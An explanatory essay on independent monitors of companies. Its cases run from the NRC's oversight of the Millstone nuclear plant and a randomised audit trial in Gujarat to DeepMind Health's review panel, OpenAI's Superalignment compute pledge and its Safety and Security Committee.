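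Jackson asked how anyone could be sure the firm would be objective once it worked for the company. The firm's president, John Beck, replied that the public and the NRC would get its reports at the same time as management. That would stop the company from editing a report, but the firm could still soften one before anybody saw it.

Dropping the clause could not have influenced reports already written unless Little Harbor had expected it. The greater risk is that it would influence the next monitor, who would know that a company can ask to lift such a ban for a firm it likes. On the other hand, a monitor paid for as long as an order lasts has a reason to keep finding problems. Little Harbor supported closing this order, which would end its full-time role, although the periodic reviews would replace some of the work.

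Markowicz suggested keeping Little Harbor on call under the order until the company had restarted Unit 2 and finished a reorganisation that was unsettling the workforce. Jackson took a similar view when the commissioners voted, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) gives her reasons. The staff had justified closing the order partly by the coming audits, which the company had only promised, and the staff themselves admitted to some "fragility" in Millstone's programmes. She wanted to make the audits binding, through a changed order or the plant's licence. The other four commissioners voted to close the order. One of them, Greta Dicus, argued that this would give the company the chance to demonstrate its commitment.

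The NRC (1999) lifted the order on 11 March, two days after it proposed the fine for the dismissals. Unit 2 restarted in May. The company kept its promise at least into the following year, when Little Harbor and the NRC presented new reviews at a public meeting.

The regulator's record was poor. In January 1999 Jackson appointed a judge to lead an independent review of dismissals at Millstone in 1996, because the inspector general had questioned how the agency handled the resulting complaints (NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999)). At the January meeting, Jackson said, "Some might argue maybe we need independent third party oversight." In April the NRC (1999) took enforcement action against the company for discriminating against three employees who had raised safety concerns.

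Northeast Utilities sold the plant to Dominion, another power company, in March 2001 (Dominion, 2002). A few months earlier, Northeast Utilities had reported that two fuel rods were missing from a storage pool, which led to a $288,000 fine in 2002. The Day's *NRC closes out safety finding at Millstone Unit 3* describes a later finding that Dominion had failed to promptly identify and correct repeated problems with a safety pump. Neither episode is good evidence about whether employees still felt free to speak up.

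### The case for recording dissent

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that Millstone and Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had severe safety problems because workers' concerns were met with neglect or retaliation. Companies can reduce that danger by letting people object, and reduce it further by keeping a written record of each objection with the decision it concerns. Executives then cannot claim that nobody warned them, and a manager who overrules an objection needs a reason she is willing to have others read beside it. A monitor can also compare old objections with what later went wrong.

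The record also protects the employee who objects, because proving when she objected gives her a much better chance of showing why she lost her job. In the valve case, the NRC inferred retaliation partly because the supervisor began noting problems with the engineers' work only on the day one of them asked to review the manual.

The NRC has a procedure of this kind for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion." It goes to a panel of colleagues who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can suggest one of the members. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal. Once the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file. Management therefore has to answer a technical objection, but everyone who rules on it works for the same agency.

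People at the top can dissent with less risk than an engineer who disagrees with her supervisor. Jackson, like the commissioner who opposed the CBS sale, lost the vote but published her reasons, and anyone in Waterford could learn from them that the audits had become voluntary.

Writing an objection takes little time, and a decision can go ahead with the objection attached, so formal dissent need not slow decisions down as managers fear. Investigating an objection takes longer, though the time varies. Markowicz told the commissioners that the company was now closing its cases in 35 days, while the NRC needed about 18 months to propose a penalty for dismissals that the company itself had reported. But an objection that can never delay a decision may be useful only after an accident. If someone warns of serious harm, a company could pause the decision for a few days, until a named executive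 has answered the warning in writing.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A file of objections would interest journalists, competitors and lawyers who are suing the company, so its lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by telephone. But people also leak when official channels don't resolve their concerns. Billie Garde, a member of Little Harbor's team, told the commissioners that if the NRC was too slow, employees would go to Congress and the press. A company can limit the risk by showing the file to a monitor who must keep it confidential, and publishing it later without sensitive details. Some legal risk will remain because an ignored warning is damaging evidence in court, but that also gives managers a good reason to take warnings seriously.

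A company might also collect dissent for show, citing the many objections it has recorded as proof of openness while changing nothing. It can easily distort a count even without meaning to. Millstone listed 33 "focus areas", parts of the organisation where the climate for raising concerns was in trouble, in mid-1997 and nine by March 1998. NRC staff noticed that the company no longer added an area if it had caught the problem early, and they concluded that the count might have stopped being useful. A monitor has to follow individual objections and find out what changed. Employees also watch what happens to objections, and Hubert Miller, an NRC regional administrator, warned that they begin to censor themselves when nobody fixes what they report.

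Fear of being identified is the hardest problem to solve. Little Harbor had to keep the names of employees who brought it safety concerns confidential, although it could not withhold them from the NRC. Confidentiality is feasible on a site with more than 2,500 workers, but in a team of ten, colleagues can often tell who wrote an objection from its contents. A small group therefore has to depend more on protecting dissenters whose identities are known. Millstone's board for reviewing discipline is a useful model because it acted before an employee was punished. However, its four members were all managers, and a dissenter would have more reason to trust a board on which an outsider could block a dismissal.

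## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Northeast Utilities chose and paid the monitor at Millstone, with the regulator's approval, and nobody could measure whether this softened the monitor's reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that measured the effect of this kind of arrangement on pollution auditors' reports at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. About half the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Independent engineers then measured the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth.

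### A strict system that nobody believed

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the factory's waste water and boiler gases, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

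The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certificates every two years, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports. Yet before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, but it lost the case.

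Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or a little under $500, for an audit. Most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The low price was another sign that many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

### What the trial changed

The regulator worked with the researchers to design a new system. They assigned 233 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system at random and left the other 240 under the old one. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

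- Choice: the researchers drew an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Fee: a central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the sampling and a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements: engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same spot and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
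- Bonus: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the factories across both systems.

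Some readings that looked false against a repeat measurement may have been honest readings taken on a good day. Pollution varies from day to day, and because auditors arranged their visits in advance, a factory could run its filters properly while the auditor was there. But factories under both systems knew when the auditor was coming, so this cannot easily explain a difference between the two systems.

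### Readings just below the limit

The signs of false reporting were clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also placed 73% of factories between 75% of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%.

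Ten invented factories, with numbers chosen to resemble these results, show how such a pattern arises.

| Factory | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 50 | 90 | 120 | 140 | 170 | 210 | 260 | 320 | 400 | 600 |
| Reported reading | 50 | 90 | 120 | 140 | 138 | 142 | 135 | 144 | 147 | 600 |

Six of the factories break the limit, but the auditor reports only J as over it. The auditor gives the other five figures between 135 and 147, so the band from 112.5 to 150 holds seven factories instead of two. The auditor could have written 60 for factory E, but an inspector who later measured 170 there would find the reported 138 much easier to believe.

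A regulator who saw only the reported readings might become suspicious, but bunching can have innocent causes. A factory may do just enough to pass because reducing pollution costs money, or a compliant regulator may have set the limit at a level most factories could already meet. If either were the cause, the engineers' readings would also have bunched below the limit, and they did not.

The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted only to protect clients would have had no reason to hide a good result. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a very low one. That explanation fits the low price of the audits.

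### More honest reports and less pollution

Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors under the new system still reported 39% of factories as just below the dust limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it. The difference therefore did not arise only because the new system attracted more honest firms. A firm could send different teams to different factories, so the individual auditors may not have been the same. Still, a regulator could not have solved the problem just by finding reputable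 firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues kept those readings because the factories had a history of violations and their other samples also showed very high pollution.

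The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. An honest report changed what a factory did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the factory. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

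### Which change mattered most

The trial tested all the changes together because it had too few factories to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would win more work even if someone occasionally checked its readings. A randomly chosen auditor whose fee did not cover the sampling would still be tempted to skip it. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

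Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

The other clue comes from the repeat measurements. Late in the second year, the engineers began checking factories under the old system, which still chose and paid their auditors. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately on these factories. Their reports on factories under the new system, where checks were already routine, did not improve. The firms may have realised that checks were now possible under the old system too. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative, but if it is right, checking a monitor's work helps even when the company insists on hiring the monitor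 itself.

The trial was also short. Over a longer period, auditors might have worked out how to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Italian towns that lost the right to choose

A later reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Every Italian municipality has auditors who review its budget and advise on it for three-year terms. Mayors in effect chose them until the government, under pressure over the national debt in 2011, ordered a random draw. National rules kept the auditors' pay within a narrow range before and after the reform.

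Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. Those dates depended on historical accident, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with similar towns that had not yet done so, in a study of 5,603 municipalities. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, fewer than 1% lived in the town and about 1% shared a surname with a local politician.

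Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this without cutting spending, by collecting over 20% more property tax, mostly from property that had previously escaped it. These results measure what the towns did, whereas the repeat measurements in Gujarat checked whether the auditors told the truth. The national government wanted larger surpluses, but residents might have preferred a lower tax bill. Still, it is hard to see why a random draw would have had this effect unless the auditors mayors chose themselves had been lenient.

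The draw also ended reappointment, which 57% of auditors had previously received. The reform had a larger effect in towns where the last auditor was in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive. It supports the reasoning behind the future-work ban in the Millstone monitor's contract.

Random selection can also bring in someone who knows less. In small towns, most of the improvement came from auditors new to municipal work, so inexperience did not prevent the reform from working there. But the updated summary of the study reports that the gains increased with an auditor's expertise, and Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between bias and information. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so a random assignment might have to last several years. A random draw also needs enough qualified candidates.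 Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and a more specialised field may have only a few.

### The reforms after the studies

Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a say in the match. Factories pay a fixed price. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo said the state had adopted "key components" of the tested system. J-PAL's account of the scheme describes the random draw and the fixed price in detail, but not how often anyone repeats a measurement.

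In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits that a project's own developer assigns. The ministry left the fees to later guidelines. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to a project, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance and that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. How closely the national system follows the Gujarat design will depend on the guidelines and on how many audits are assigned at random.

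Someone also has to act on honest reports. Mongabay India found that almost half the approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025. The boards often depend on other authorities to close a factory.

Italy partly reversed its reform. In December 2019 the larger municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Judgements that nobody can measure again

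The trial could expose false reports because an engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument. Carbon offsets are harder to audit. They are credits a company buys to fund emission cuts elsewhere, and each project's developer hires and pays the auditor who approves it. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, report that more than 80% of the credits issued might not reflect real cuts. Giles thinks auditors may unconsciously favour the developers who pay them, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

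A random draw and a central fund would remove that incentive, but the auditors' work would still be hard to check. A project deserves carbon credits only if it is "additional", meaning that its emissions cuts would not have happened without the money from selling the credits. Giles and Coglianese argue that no measurement can prove this, as quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. A critic replied that buyers no longer depend on an auditor's yes or no, because they can now consult ratings that place each project on a scale of risk. But a rating is also a judgement about what would have happened without that money.

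Freedom from pressure is also hard to check twice. Suppose one monitor reports that a company's safety staff can refuse a launch without fear, and a second monitor interviews the same people two weeks later. Their answers may change because they trust one interviewer more, or because a manager reacted badly to the first interviews. If the monitors disagree, no instrument can show which of them is right.

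A second reviewer can still repeat the part of the job that relies on documents. She could take a random fifth of the decisions the monitor examined, read the same test results without knowing the monitor's conclusions, and then compare her conclusions with the monitor's. This would expose a monitor who had not done the reading, as the engineers in Gujarat exposed auditors who had not taken the samples. It would not reveal whether a manager had kept an alarming result out of the file.

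## DeepMind Health's review panel and OpenAI's promised share of computing power

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, also paid for its own monitor but gave up most of the control a funder usually has. In 2016 it set up a health unit, DeepMind Health, and invited nine outsiders to review the unit's work with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The reviewers could investigate what they liked and publish what they found.

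The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app, and nobody told the patients. Many people feared that such records would end up with Google. DeepMind promised on its website that the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

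### A monitor with a free hand

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had picked the members himself for their expertise and integrity. They elected Julian Huppert, a former MP, as chair. They worked unpaid, with a budget of £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without anyone's approval. When they spent £59,315, DeepMind covered the difference. They had signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. Their only duty was to publish a report each year.

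The panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined the app, the servers and the data centre and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel published the firm's findings in full. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would consider doing the same. It told him it had no need to, because it knew its software was secure.

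The panel also commissioned a law firm to examine the Royal Free transfer. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. In the same week as the panel's report, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law. The panel left the commissioner to judge whether the transfer was legal, because that was the hospital's responsibility. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained that the report answered "none of the obvious questions" about the copying. That is a fair criticism of the panel's remit, which covered DeepMind but not the hospital.

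### The panel's warning about Google

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far the unit could "insulate itself" if Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still bind the unit, but many of its promises went further than the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind find a way to make those promises reliable even if its leaders changed or Alphabet overruled them.

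The reviewers also had doubts about the website promise. A breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud service, and some readers might think this broke the promise. Renting storage from Google is very different from letting Google combine medical records with its users' accounts, so the panel asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

The same report records changes to the panel's terms. Members would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work had become unsustainable. A DeepMind executive would have the final say on new members. DeepMind would also get at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers published outside the annual report, so that it could respond, but none of the changes let it edit their findings.

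### The health team moves to Google

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) said that Google's scale would bring the app to far more patients and that the hospitals would keep control of their data, but they did not mention the panel. DeepMind confirmed to the BBC that the panel was "unlikely" to continue in its current form (*Google accused of 'trust demolition' over health app*).

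The phrase in that headline came from Julia Powles, a lawyer who had followed the project closely. She thought DeepMind had done exactly what it had promised not to do. DeepMind replied that the move did not affect the hospitals' control of the data. Sam Smith of medConfidential told The Verge (2018) that the company had been adamant it wouldn't give data to Google, but "that didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google".

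Powles also argued that the promise had always been meaningless without a contract behind it, as quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. This was true of the unit's separation from Google, but less true of its use of data. The panel had read the hospital contracts and found clear restrictions on how DeepMind could use patients' records. DeepMind cited these restrictions when it defended the move. Huppert, who had by then stepped down as chair, said he was confident the hospitals would stay in control.

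According to Huppert's later account, the panel ended because DeepMind Health ended. The research projects went back to the main part of DeepMind, the applied work went to Google Health, and neither kept an equivalent panel. He thinks the panel caused real improvements but did not last long enough for the public to get used to its work.

He also describes a drawback of the panel's freedom to publish. The reviewers had a right to know what was happening inside DeepMind Health, but because they had signed no secrecy agreement, nobody could tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the reviewers had "full access to our work". That may well have been accurate, but a decision to move the unit would be made higher up in the company. A monitor could have access to both the unit's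 work and the parent company's confidential matters if it agreed to keep specified secrets for a limited time and retained the right to publish its conclusions.

### A fifth of what, and by when

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a "Superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, or "compute". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Their research needed large numbers of specialised chips, which OpenAI also needed to build and run commercial products. A company can therefore weaken a safety team without overruling it, by using the chips elsewhere.

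OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. OpenAI first dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort it was starting with the new team. Later in the post, it dedicated the same share "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second version, chips used by other teams might count toward the 20%.

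Three weeks later, Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan that "secured to date" meant all the computing power OpenAI could already use or had ordered (Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). That fixed the total as of July 2023, so the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company bought more chips. But the South China Morning Post described the promise as 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips OpenAI had yet to buy.

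The timing was no clearer. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Leike had told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount, or much more. So it was also uncertain whether offering chips that the team did not use would count as keeping the promise.

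### What the team received

The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was merging the team into its broader research.

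Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

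All of them were anonymous. Some feared for their jobs, and some feared losing shares in the company, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and was changing the agreements. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment on the computing power. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

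In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for profitable work. If the percentage is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in, say, early 2024, the team's share of the July 2023 total would be higher. But OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow at least tenfold for 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one. According to all the accounts, the team received far less than an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected, but no published record shows exactly how much.

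Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, but the verdict is little evidence of whether OpenAI delivered the 20%, since the jurors did not have to decide that. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News). Under cross-examination she acknowledged that commercial products needed computing power, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)).

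### Making the promise checkable

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has ordered 15,000 more, which arrive at once. It promises a safety team 20% of the computing power it has secured, over four years. The team gets 500 chips in the first year, 1,000 in the second, 1,500 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. One chip running for a year is a chip-year, so the team receives 5,000 chip-years. Over the same period, the company keeps buying chips and uses 375,000 chip-years in total. Other teams use 15,000 of those for work the company also calls safety research.

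| Reading of the promise | Chip-years owed | Chip-years counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 25,000 chips, in every year | 20,000 | 5,000 | Broken |
| The same, counting other teams' safety research | 20,000 | 20,000 | Kept |
| 20% of one year's use of the original chips, spread over four years | 5,000 | 5,000 | Kept |
| 20% of everything the company uses in the four years | 75,000 | 5,000 | Broken |

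After one year the team has 500 chips, or 2% of the original 25,000. A reporter could accurately write that the team has received a tenth of what it was promised, and the company could accurately reply that the rest is coming. OpenAI could in principle still say that, because the four-year period in its promise does not end until July 2027.

To rule this out, a company would have to state the denominator as a number of chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each kind of chip, and say which orders it includes. It would need a date for each instalment, such as 5% by the end of the first year. It would also have to keep a ledger of which team used the chips, which the software that assigns jobs can log, and which requests were refused. Otherwise, a team that was denied chips could be mistaken for one that didn't want them. Somebody outside management would have to read the ledger and be free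 to publish the result. A company's own board may not be enough. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in the Musk case that the board had lacked confidence that it was properly informed.

Companies treat their total computing power as a commercial secret, but the reader could check the total in private and publish only the percentage delivered. A harder objection is that a quota encourages waste, since a team can use up its chip-hours on pointless experiments. Leike told Filan that his team still had to work out how to use the computing power wisely. A company could address this by promising to grant the team's requests up to the limit and letting unused hours carry over to the next year.

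### How a reorganisation ends a promise

In 2017 DeepMind assured its reviewers that their funding would be an ongoing commitment. A year later DeepMind Health no longer existed, so DeepMind never had to break that commitment by dismissing them. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the promised 20% of computing power, but it dissolved the team that had been asking for it. Because OpenAI had promised the computing power to a problem as well as a team, it could say that other researchers were still working on the problem.

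There were reasonable arguments for both reorganisations, and a company would be foolish to promise never to reorganise. Google could put far more people to work on a hospital app than DeepMind could. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate team would. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI chose to fold its researchers into the wider research group "rather than keep them cloistered".

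A promise can survive a reorganisation if someone else has to consent to ending it. Murdoch's company had to reverse its transfer of the Times titles in 1982, and forty years later it still needed a minister to release it from its undertakings. DeepMind and OpenAI needed no such consent, although an agreement with two states covers OpenAI's present safety committee. Even without a regulator, a company can attach its promise to the work, so that any department taking over the work also takes on the monitor and the ledger. It can also agree to give public notice before ending the arrangement and to let the monitor publish a final report. Under those terms, DeepMind could still have moved Streams to Google, but Google would have had to keep the reviewers or announce that it was dropping them. OpenAI would have had to publish how much of the promised 20% it had delivered by May 2024.

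## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its agreement with two states

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team without outside approval, but it needed Delaware and California to accept a much larger reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and of California, OpenAI's home state, could object when it wanted to restructure its business to raise money more easily.

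OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no control over the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by staff of two groups that work on AI policy and safety. OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from both attorneys general.

Under the final structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

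At OpenAI, the insulated group is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. When OpenAI formed it in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it.

### What the committee can stop

The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) reached with OpenAI sets out the committee's powers. When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers all the committee's decisions. This is a strong promise, because directors of a public benefit corporation would normally balance its public purpose against the shareholders' interests.

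It is also hard to check, because nobody can see what a director considered, and the mission itself can be a reason to release a model quickly. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this could approve a lucrative release without considering the money. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears could bias the committee towards speed.

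The committee's second power is "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which the company and the Foundation must grant it by contract. OpenAI must send the contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. The agreement ties the right to the committee's practice before the restructuring and to a September 2024 board resolution, which is also unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

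The agreement is clearer about releases. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority. DeepMind's health reviewers had no such protection. But the clause does not let the state veto the change.

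The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company's directors receive, including anything about safety. This guards against directors who withhold information from him, but it does much less if managers never give the directors that information.

### Staff and directors

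The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. The clause sets no amount, unlike OpenAI's earlier pledge of 20% of its computing power, but if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation may not have made much use of it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may still think the Foundation has an oversight role, but his answer suggests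 that oversight was not the first thing he associated with it.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this clause. But the company has to supply only what the Foundation reasonably requires, so if the Foundation never asked for staff, the company probably hasn't violated the clause. OpenAI can also point out that its own safety teams inform the committee. Its *Update on safety and security practices* promised regular contact between them and reports on current and future models. Those teams know the models best, but their careers depend on the company the committee is supposed to check, just as the careers of Boeing's certification engineers depended on Boeing.

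The Foundation's directors decide whether to ask for more resources, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. Those who serve on both boards have to press the company for resources while also answering for its growth. The agreement requires them to attend yearly training on their duties to each board, delivered partly by the company's compliance officer. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board judges who qualifies.

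California also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter who was not on the company's board. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that the Foundation still had no such director. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

That complaint was soon out of date. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. He also joined the committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment a year after the agreement, calls this "the bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's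 eleven directors still sit on both boards.

The committee has changed more than the board has. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee had four members in November 2025, and that only Kolter was not on the company's board. If the other three still serve, two of the committee's five members now answer only to the Foundation.

On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A director chosen to reassure the public would probably not open with that. But he did not ask readers to trust him, and wrote that they should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

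### What the states and the public receive

At least once a year, the company must publish a report that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found none by early September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The agreement gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has a little longer because the report should cover a full year. The agreement also does not specify what the report must contain. Not For Private Gain wants it to explain when the committee has used its powers, how OpenAI tells the committee about incidents and what resources the committee has, with numbers.

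California's attorney general can also ask questions in private. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The clause does not mention the safety committee, so the state has no express right to question Kolter or his colleagues about a particular release.

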